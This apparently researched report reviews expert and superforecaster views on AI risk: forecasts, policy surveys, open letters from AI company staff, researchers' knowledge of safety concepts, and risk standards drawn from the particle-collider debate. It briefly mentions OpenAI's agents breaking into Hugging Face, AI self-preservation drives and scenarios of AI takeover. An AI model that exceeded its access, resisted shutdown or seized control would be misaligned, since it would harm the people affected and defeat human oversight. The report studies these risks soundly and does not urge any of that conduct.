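In spring 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* that METR measured 3.1 hours for Mythos before the survey closed. The panel's broader expectations have changed little. On a ten-level scale of how much AI will matter by 2040, the average forecast rose over nine months by 0.2 among experts who answered both times and by 0.4 among superforecasters.

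### The Millennium Prize forecasts

Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey made forecasts about AI's ability to do 39 particular tasks. Grace and colleagues called a task feasible once a leading laboratory could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem or similar within 27 years, and expected it to prove theorems fit for a top journal within 22 years.

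Two years later, the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter put the chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A proof this important also meets the milestone for publishable theorems.

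Neither forecast ruled this out, so the size of the error depends on how likely the forecasters thought an early solution was. If we assume for simplicity that the chance was the same every year, a 50% chance over 27 years means about a 7% chance in the first three years, and a 60% chance by 2040 means about 6% in the first year. Most forecasters probably expected the chance to grow as AI improved, which would make these early figures lower.

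One such surprise could be bad luck, but forecasts underestimated AI progress on the Olympiad, the benchmarks and the Millennium Prize problem. These errors are not independent evidence, since one mistaken belief about the general pace of AI could explain them all. AI researchers have not always underestimated progress, either. Their later forecasts gave later dates than those from 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare, and earlier dates for only three.

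### From short-range accuracy to extinction

Accurate short-range forecasters did not share a view of the long-term risks, although the tournament's organisers had hoped they would. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero. The range of skill was narrow and few of the questions were about AI, so a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed, but at present short-range accuracy does not help in deciding whose extinction estimate to trust.

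Waiting will do little to show whether superforecasters or AI experts are right. Superforecasters put the probability of no AI catastrophe by 2030 at 99.99% and AI experts put it at 99.65%, so reaching 2030 without one would barely favour either group. Even reaching 2100 without one would be only weak evidence, because superforecasters give that outcome a probability of 97.87% and experts 88%. Someone who began by thinking the two groups equally likely to be right should then favour the superforecasters by only 53% to 47%.

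Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) foresaw this problem in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, published before the tournament began. They also warned that it is hard to find near-term events that stand in for the long-term outcome.

Many superforecasters gave low figures partly because they expected powerful AI to take a long time, and AI's rapid progress has made that assumption look weaker. Their median estimate rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070. Superforecasters who accept that AI is arriving sooner than expected therefore have a reason to raise their estimates severalfold, but not to adopt the experts' 6%. The rest of the gap reflects disagreement that benchmark scores do not resolve, about whether advanced AI would turn against people, whether people would give it control of critical systems and whether anyone could stop it.

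The next large set of tournament questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have been much more accurate about timing. The two groups could still disagree about extinction, because they disagreed even when both assumed that AGI would arrive.

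## Policies AI researchers support in surveys and open letters

In surveys, AI researchers have supported safety research, regulation and international oversight more readily than a halt to AI development. Open letters have called for a similar range of policies, and more than a thousand people working at AI companies signed a July 2026 letter. Unlike surveys, open letters don't record the views of those who disagree.

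### Trust, publication and military work in 2019

The 2019 survey in which machine learning researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 2% also included questions on policy. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report answers from 524 of the 3,030 conference authors they contacted, or 17%. (The forecasting paper from the same survey counts 2,652 people contacted.)

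Respondents rated how much they would trust various organisations to act in the public's interest if those organisations could "strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI", on a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (a great deal). Non-governmental scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored above 2, the European Union 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73. By contrast, the American public trusted the military more than the United Nations in a 2018 survey, giving them 1.56 and 1.06 respectively.

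Zhang and colleagues point out that the most trusted bodies had little part in developing or managing AI. Organisations are easier to trust when they have had few chances to disappoint people. OpenAI was among the more trusted companies, but it had announced only six months earlier that it would no longer be purely a non-profit.

A majority of respondents (59%) agreed that research institutions should practise "pre-publication review", meaning a strong norm or policy of seriously discussing a paper's ethical implications before releasing it. This is a mild commitment, because a discussion doesn't oblige anyone to hold a paper back. Most (84%) said a general description of the methods "must be shared every time", but only 22% said the same of the trained model, which is the part that someone could misuse most directly. Five years later, most respondents to the UCL survey wanted advanced models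 to be open source.

In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have higher priority. The questionnaire described safety as making AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at following its operator's intentions, goals that few engineers would oppose. Respondents also rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage thirteen issues over the next ten years. They gave less importance than the public did to keeping AI aligned with human values, and they rated the risks of competition between the United States and China lowest, at 1.8 out of 3, compared with the public's 2.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have thought the danger real but doubted that companies and governments could manage it.

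Among the researchers surveyed, 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision. By comparison, 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics software. If their organisation decided to work on autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to.

AI company staff have also acted on such objections, which takes more commitment than promising to resign in a questionnaire. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a computer vision project for the US Department of Defense, and Google did not renew the contract. In 2026, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign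 open letter*. By then, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that act without human control.

### Experts and voters on who should manage AI

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 120 authors from leading machine learning conferences and 400 registered American voters in October 2023. It asked who should manage "the majority of risks" from advanced AI and offered three answers: the companies developing it, national governments, or a combination of international treaties, intergovernmental bodies and non-governmental organisations.

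More than half of each group chose the international answer. About 15% of the experts and 26% of the voters chose companies, which leaves at most 35% of experts and 24% of voters for national governments. The international answer was broad, covering anything from a binding treaty to the work of a charity. Some people may also have chosen it only because they distrusted companies and national governments.

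Experts were more likely than voters to favour accelerating AI progress or maintaining its rate, while voters were more likely to favour slowing it down or pausing it indefinitely. Voters also considered AI's risks more likely and more damaging than experts did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say which group is right, since experts may play down dangers they help create and voters may react to vivid subjects such as terrorism.

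The expert sample is very weak. Only 118 of the 8,000 people emailed, about 1.5%, finished the survey. The email's subject line included the phrase "Societal-Scale AI Risks", which probably appealed to worried researchers, and the question about speed came after 36 ratings of possible harms. Both would tend to increase support for slowing down. If they did, AI researchers in general differed from the voters even more than the study found. In the much larger AI Impacts survey that month, slightly more researchers preferred faster progress than slower.

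### More regulation, but no halt

In a 2024 survey published the following year, the Pew Research Center asked 1,013 AI experts in the United States whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Among the experts, 56% answered "not far enough", as did 58% of the public. The two groups were much closer on this question than they were on the speed of AI development in the study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues. A person can want stricter testing or liability rules without wanting AI to advance more slowly.

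However, 53% of the experts had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and 55% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use it responsibly. Many of those who wanted more regulation must therefore have doubted the government, the companies, or both. That may help explain why international bodies were rated so highly in other surveys, although few of them have regulated AI.

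For a report published in March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional body for AI researchers, asked 475 respondents about more radical policies. 70% opposed halting research aimed at AGI until there is a way to control such systems fully and safely, but 82% thought that if private companies develop AGI, it should be publicly owned.

These answers can be consistent. Most of the same respondents doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI, and someone who thinks AGI is distant can support public ownership without expecting it to affect anyone soon, whereas a halt would affect their own field immediately. "Fully" is also a demanding condition, and a researcher might favour a pause until control is good enough but reject one that could last for ever. The 2026 survey reported by Sandle found that more than half of AI researchers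 favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Unlike the AAAI poll, it combined slowing with stopping, so it does not show that most researchers now want a halt.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, the signers included the leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to sign.

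Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, refused to sign the open letter calling for a pause in AI development because he disagreed with its premise. OpenAI's Sam Altman said it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Some people who feared advanced AI also objected, because they thought nobody could enforce a pause on developers with their own hardware and the threat of regulation might make some developers hurry. The organisers at first accepted names without checking them, so the signature count was unreliable.

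The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), published two months after the pause letter, calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Unlike the pause letter, it proposed no restrictions.

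Pollsters have since put the same sentence to other groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% of American voters agreed with it in 2023, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 93% of the audience at the Harvard event before it began. An open letter signed by the undergraduates who agreed would have listed about 110 names without showing that most of those asked had not agreed.

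In October 2025, another statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted among them only six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind, four of OpenAI, and none of Meta or xAI. The head of the Chinese company Z.ai signed, though company leaders generally did not.

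The count does not show why the others did not sign. They may have rejected the idea, feared for their jobs or never considered signing. Supporting a ban on superintelligence is also awkward for people whose employers are trying to build it.

The 2025 statement did not specify what a prohibition would require. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China ban the largest training runs, track AI chips and inspect how their owners use them. They would also restrict some research, because better algorithms could let developers get around a limit on computing power. A scientist could easily sign the statement and still oppose legal limits on research.

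### The July 2026 letter

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of AI companies warn the US government that automating AI research could speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the government to support international work on technical and political tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of such research. Such tools might let governments verify that every company had slowed down, but the signers do not specify any.

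The signers also do not ask anyone to slow down now. ABC7's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), is wrong about this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, said that "they don't want a pause" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). He said they want the option to slow down later, with a third party's support.

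The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is therefore partly a statement of company policy.

Meta was divided. On the day its chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) reports his remarks along with three objections from others:

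- The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down.
- Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the companies, "They could just stop."
- Some critics suspected large companies of seeking rules that would keep out competitors.

Sinofsky is right that a company can stop by itself for a while. OpenAI paused some of its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. But a longer halt would mostly let others catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would reach its level in about six months. The signers want an international effort because they expect no country to slow down alone, which also answers Catalini. Whether China would join is unknown. The suspicion about competitors is hard to test, because sincere and cynical companies could sign the same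 letter.

Some people who fear AI thought the letter was too weak. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted it to include an option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi also preferred that wording but thought many fewer people would have signed a letter that said "stop". In the same post, thezvi called the letter's language about "emerging risks" "maximally ambiguous on purpose".

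Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others had backed another letter that month, in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Anthropic did not sign it. The company replied that it had never sought a ban on such models, but warned that people could misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks and that authoritarian governments might overtake the United States (Willison, 2026).

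### How many employees signed

A launch-day tally by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, lists 1,134 signers. By early August there were 1,324. Andrew Trask made a rough estimate of how large a share of each company had signed by the evening of the launch, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, and thezvi published it:

| Employer | Signers | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
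| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares do not measure support, because the 90% of Anthropic staff who had not signed include people who disagreed, people who had not seen the letter and people who never sign open letters. The signers also include non-researchers, such as recruiters, sales staff and a content producer. The Google figure is especially doubtful, because it may divide the number of signers from all of Google by what seems to be a much smaller workforce.

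Social pressure could have affected the numbers in either direction. Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders had signed, so an employee there might have felt that signing was expected, or at least safe. But 267 of the first 1,134 signers, almost a quarter, stayed anonymous, perhaps because they worried about colleagues, future employers or the public. Former OpenAI employees alleged in a 2024 open letter that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*.

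Fifteen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the superintelligence statement by November 2025, and more than a thousand people from the same companies signed the July letter on its first day. Concern may well have grown between the two, but the difference in signatures doesn't measure by how much, because the July letter contained a much milder request, had the support of management at two of the companies, and came a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

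### One text, several reasons

Signers of the July letter gave very different explanations for their support. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A third OpenAI employee, Vie McCoy, was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any permanent pause. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan. Christian Ryan of Anthropic supported an American-led effort for the sake of "the liberties of the free world".

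All five could honestly sign the letter because it concerns only preparation. If a government built the tools and proposed to use them, Carroll and McCoy might well disagree about whether it should.

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, released in November as Anthropic prepared to go public, accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about its dangers, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". It does not propose a specific policy, such as a law or a pause.

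The Center for AI Safety published the letter on 18 November, and about 430 people had signed it by the next evening (Frank 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*). They included Soares, who thinks that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, a leader of the movement to accelerate AI. Thomas Dietterich, who had criticised the AI Impacts survey for its "AI-doomer" perspective, also signed. These signatories agree about one company's conduct, but they would probably give that company contradictory advice.

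None of the roughly 90 signers shown on the statement's website lists a current job at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. The statement is therefore evidence of how outsiders, including some former allies, view Anthropic, not of what AI company staff believe. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the company wants to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that careful AI development can succeed commercially.

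### What people inside the companies put their names to

Unlike anonymous surveys, open letters show who supports a policy. Zhang and colleagues did not release individual answers because readers might have recognised people in such a small field, so their data cannot show whether the heads of research at the leading companies share the majority's views. The July letter shows which of them publicly support its request. Journalists and legislators will probably remind the signatories of the letter if their companies later oppose such tools.

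Signatures also let people see who agrees with them. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The Center for AI Safety gave a similar purpose for its 2023 statement. This may encourage others to speak, since researchers can underestimate how many colleagues share their opinions, as the language researchers surveyed by Michael and colleagues did. Visible agreement could matter even more between rival companies, each reluctant to slow down unless it expects the others to.

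A letter's effect depends partly on its audience. Google's staff could threaten to resign over Project Maven, but the signers of the July letter have no comparable leverage over the US government. The Trump administration has argued that international AI governance would hinder the country in its competition with China.

Two signers later responded very differently to similar fears. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). In November, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests alignment methods, agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone. Hubinger wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve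 alignment for superintelligence", but thought that current models posed little risk and that Anthropic was trying its best, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*.

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further than the letter he had signed in July by addressing the current pace of development and not only future options. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

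The views of less prominent employees are harder to find out. Nolan spoke to three former Anthropic employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed". The five sources had reasons to talk to a reporter, and Adler was describing his own acquaintances. An anonymous vote of all staff on the July letter's request, with an option to disagree, would measure opinion inside the companies better than the interviews or the signatures.

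## What researchers know about the risks they judge

Researchers can estimate the probability of extinction, or sign a letter about it, without having studied how their technology could cause a catastrophe. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field tested 111 AI experts' knowledge of the subject and asked their opinions. Most of the 1,090 people Field emailed had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Field also wrote to about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers on the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

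### Eight concepts

Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. The safety concepts were:

- the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests;
- scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people;
- instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation;
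- coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

| Concept | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

In the study, 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had at least heard the term, so more had heard of it than the 21% given in the study's abstract.

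Many respondents didn't know machine learning terms either. Forty-three per cent had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation (choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on the training data), and 41 per cent had at most heard of Markov random fields, a family of statistical models. AI is a large field, and its researchers often know little outside their specialism.

A vocabulary test can also miss people who know an idea by another name. About half of respondents (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. This is close to the idea of instrumental convergence, a term far fewer of them knew well.

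### Tools and agents

Respondents also rated nine statements about AI, and Field found that certain beliefs tended to go together. Respondents with a "controllable tool" outlook tended to believe that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those with an "uncontrollable agent" outlook tended to believe that advanced systems will try to preserve themselves and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Respondents who leaned towards the "controllable tool" outlook wanted AGI sooner and knew less about the safety concepts.

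These sets of beliefs do not divide the respondents into two camps. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. They may think that the danger is real and that newspapers exaggerate it. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25. At a correlation of 0.25, one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

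The safety researchers' answers differed most from those of the other groups. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated at 1.57 on average, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But all their published averages are multiples of one seventh, so they seem to come from seven people, most of them from the fellowship.

### Does study cause concern?

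The respondents who knew least about the safety concepts were the least concerned. Field infers that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises, and recommends teaching the concepts first.

Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the link was weak (a correlation of −0.23, or about 5% of the variation). The gap appears larger for scalable oversight. Of those who knew the concept well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. But only about 26 of the 111 respondents (23%) knew the concept that well, and 15% of 26 is four people. The seven safety researchers gave the statement an average of 1.29, which is too low for any of them to have agreed with it. If all seven were among the 26, the share without them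 is four of nineteen, or 21%. That is still below 41%, but the difference depends on very few people.

Even a strong correlation would not show that knowing these terms makes people worry about AI, because those who start to worry will look for what others have written and soon come across the terms. Safety researchers are the clearest example, since most presumably chose the job because they were already concerned.

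The concepts also come from a community that largely believes AI poses a catastrophic risk. Coherent extrapolated volition, for instance, was proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to warn that AI could kill everyone. A test of theological vocabulary would probably find that the highest scorers are more religious than average, but this wouldn't show that atheists disbelieve because they haven't read enough. Similarly, a sceptic may not know the concepts because they read a summary of the argument for AI risk, found it unconvincing and read no further.

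The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning. Someone could use Field's reasoning to argue that people fear AI because they don't understand how it works. Field instead attributes the result to concerned people being interested in future systems rather than the failures of existing ones. That is plausible, but sceptics could explain their own gaps in knowledge in a similar way.

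In a small experiment within Field's survey, each respondent read one of four randomly assigned texts and then rated the statements again. Three texts were warnings by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article about preventing misuse of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the change could be due to chance, and even Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario had much the same effect as the *Wired* article. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, and the reading took them less than five minutes, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

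Longer exposure had little more effect in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where four months of argument with worried experts hardly changed the superforecasters' views. Information alone seems rarely to change the minds of people who already have a view. It may matter more for students who have not yet formed one. The best test would be to follow a group of students for several years and measure their concern before and after they encounter the arguments.

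Some of Field's sceptics had clearly thought about the arguments. One complained that the reading extrapolated naively from a graph. Another wrote that language models have no motivations of their own and lack the reasoning needed to produce new knowledge. AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 have made the point about new knowledge outdated, but not the one about motivation.

### Specialists who agree on the danger but not on its form

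Specialists in AI risk are the most concerned about it, as would be expected if knowledge of the risk leads to concern. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leading figures in the field polled attendees, 59 of whom allowed their answers to be published. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. AI researchers gave medians of 5% or 10% for similar outcomes in 2023, but they were asked only about outcomes caused by AI, while the summit poll covered any cause.

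Selection alone could produce this result, even if knowledge had no effect on opinion. The lowest of the 59 answers was 5%, so even the least worried person at the summit was about as worried as the median AI researcher. Someone who studied the arguments and concluded that the risk was one in ten thousand would probably have moved on to other work and not been invited. We would need to hear from those people too to learn how studying the arguments affects opinion. One researcher also objected that the organisers had mainly invited people from one of several circles that work on existential risk.

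In the summit poll, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more of the field's resources to go towards stopping people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. On average, respondents wanted slightly less to go towards preventing a takeover by AI itself. They also chose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy came near the top, and only 15% chose technical safety research. Those who didn't choose it may still think it important, since the question was about additional resources.

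In an earlier poll, specialists agreed little about how an AI catastrophe would happen. In 2020, 75 of 135 invited researchers in AI safety and governance answered a survey in which they assumed that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and divided 100% probability among five scenarios and "other scenarios". The median for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%.

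These medians are similar because many respondents had strong opinions that cancelled out, not because respondents considered every scenario about equally likely. About three quarters gave at least one scenario 5% or less, while every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. Respondents were also unsure, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Since entering the field, 69% had become less convinced of the scenario in which a misaligned AI system takes control, the one most associated with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

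AI specialists' disagreement about the most likely cause of a catastrophe doesn't mean the danger is small. But they have no past AI catastrophes to point to for each possible cause, and their shared conclusion seems to rest on a general argument about powerful systems rather than on a mechanism that most of them have examined and accepted. Without an agreed mechanism, it is harder to choose safeguards, because a measure that stops a dictator from using AI may do nothing about an AI that no human controls.

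### The certainty trough

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) proposes that the people most certain about a technology are those one step removed from the technical work, such as managers who rely on the results but see only the finished figures. MacKenzie, a sociologist who had studied the guidance of nuclear missiles, argued that the people who produce the technical knowledge have some doubts about it, because they have seen the failed tests and the convenient assumptions. People far from the work, or opposed to it, are the least certain. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the line dips in the middle, which gives the trough its name. MacKenzie calls it an oversimplification to expect that those who work most closely with a technology trust it most and those who know nothing about it fear it.

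Scholars have debated the idea mostly in relation to climate models. *Integrating knowledges for climate change* (Shackley and Wynne, 1995) used it to examine the strained relations between climate modellers and the researchers who study the effects of climate change. Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found the pattern too simple. So many groups contribute to a climate model that its producers are hard to separate from its users. Modellers were also sometimes worse than users at spotting a model's shortcomings, which suggests that insiders' doubts are not always the best informed.

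O'Donovan and colleagues cite MacKenzie's idea as a prediction for AI, and conclude from their survey of more than 4,000 researchers that those closest to the technology are more uncertain about it. Their published results do not establish this, because they show only that AI researchers hold many different opinions. Researchers can disagree without any of them being uncertain, as when fifty are sure that AGI is coming and fifty are sure that it is not. Testing the prediction would have required measuring how certain each researcher was and how closely they worked with the technology.

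The survey's closest evidence on MacKenzie's certainty trough comes from comparing sectors. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. If company researchers are the closest to AI, because companies build the most capable systems, this result is evidence against the trough. But many companies only use AI that others have built, and their staff would be one step removed from the technology, like the people MacKenzie described as confident.

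AI also complicates the idea because being confident that the technology will work is different from being confident that it will be safe. In the 2025 interviews on automated AI research, staff at frontier companies were more confident than academics that the technology would work, but the people with little concern about the risks were mostly academics. Confidence that a missile will work is largely confidence that it will hit its target, whereas people who expect an AI system to be more capable may have more reason to fear it.

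### The collider and the expected deaths

Physicists have had to estimate the chance that their own experiment would destroy the world. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to open a particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it could produce a "killer strangelet", a lump of a hypothetical substance called strange matter that would convert everything it touched. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, lists five things that would all have to be true:

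1. Stable strange matter exists.
2. Small lumps of it can hold together with a negative electric charge, which would attract ordinary nuclei.
3. The collider can make such lumps.
4. A lump survives the collisions that slow it down in the surrounding matter.
5. It then fuses with nuclei and grows until it has consumed the Earth.

Physicists generally consider the theoretical arguments against the first three convincing, and without those three there is no danger. Cosmic rays provide further evidence, because they have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, including on the Moon. If these collisions readily made killer strangelets, the Moon would no longer exist and astronomers would see stars being destroyed.

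Two groups used such observations to calculate an upper limit on the risk. A panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, concluded that the chance of rapid disaster over the collider's planned ten years was below 2 in 100 million, and called this limit "safe and stringent". Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected by multiplying it by the world's population at the time:

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120

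A risk at that limit would have the same expected death toll as an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Kent doubted that any government would have approved such an experiment.

The panel's leader, Alvaro de Rujula, called the multiplication "absurd". His objection has some merit, because 2 in 100 million is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. Even if the true risk were zero, the cosmic-ray evidence could not have produced a much lower limit, because only a limited number of comparable collisions have occurred in nature. Kent accepts this, and agrees that the risk is zero if current theory is right. But several physicists had presented the upper limit as sufficient reassurance by itself. Kent argues that if we have no other reassurance, we have to ask whether we would go ahead knowing that the risk really was that high.

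### Errors in the physicists' probabilities

Some of the physicists' statements were wrong. The CERN panel wrote that its result made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Its limit on the risk works out to 2 in a billion per year. If the risk were that high every year, the chance of at least one disaster over 500 million years would be about 63%.

The other group, Busza and three colleagues, wrote the safety review on which Brookhaven relied. The first version said that limits on the risk as weak as about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent suspects a mistake in the reasoning about the Moon. On the group's most cautious assumptions, if the collider were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 killer strangelets on the Moon. The Moon would almost certainly not have survived, so the fact that it did rules out a near-certain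 disaster. But if the chance of disaster at the collider were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon would be one. The Moon would then have had a chance of e⁻¹, or about 37%, of surviving, so its survival does not rule out a risk of that size.

After Kent's criticism, the group removed the reassuring descriptions. In the revised paper, it bases its case on the theoretical arguments and declines to say what level of risk would be acceptable. According to Kent, Brookhaven does not seem to have asked the government to reconsider its approval, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the first version.

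The experiments went ahead without causing a catastrophe, but this proves very little about how risky they were. Even if the risk had been at the CERN panel's upper limit, the chance of surviving ten years would have been 99.999998%.

### How small a risk is small enough?

Better physics can lower the limit on a risk, but it can't determine how low the limit has to be. Kent discusses several standards, which differ enormously:

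| Standard | Highest acceptable risk of global catastrophe per year |
|---|---|
| No greater than the risk of extinction from an asteroid | About 1 in 10⁹ |
| As strict as British rules on radioactive waste | About 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| The same, but also counting future generations | About 1 in 10²² |

The British rules required operators to keep reducing risks until they were below one in a million per year. Kent assumes that a typical accident covered by the rules would kill about five people, and scales the limit down in proportion for an accident that would kill six billion. The last row also counts everyone who might live if ten billion people inhabited the Earth for another billion years. With lifespans of a hundred years, that is 10¹⁷ lives, about ten million times today's population.

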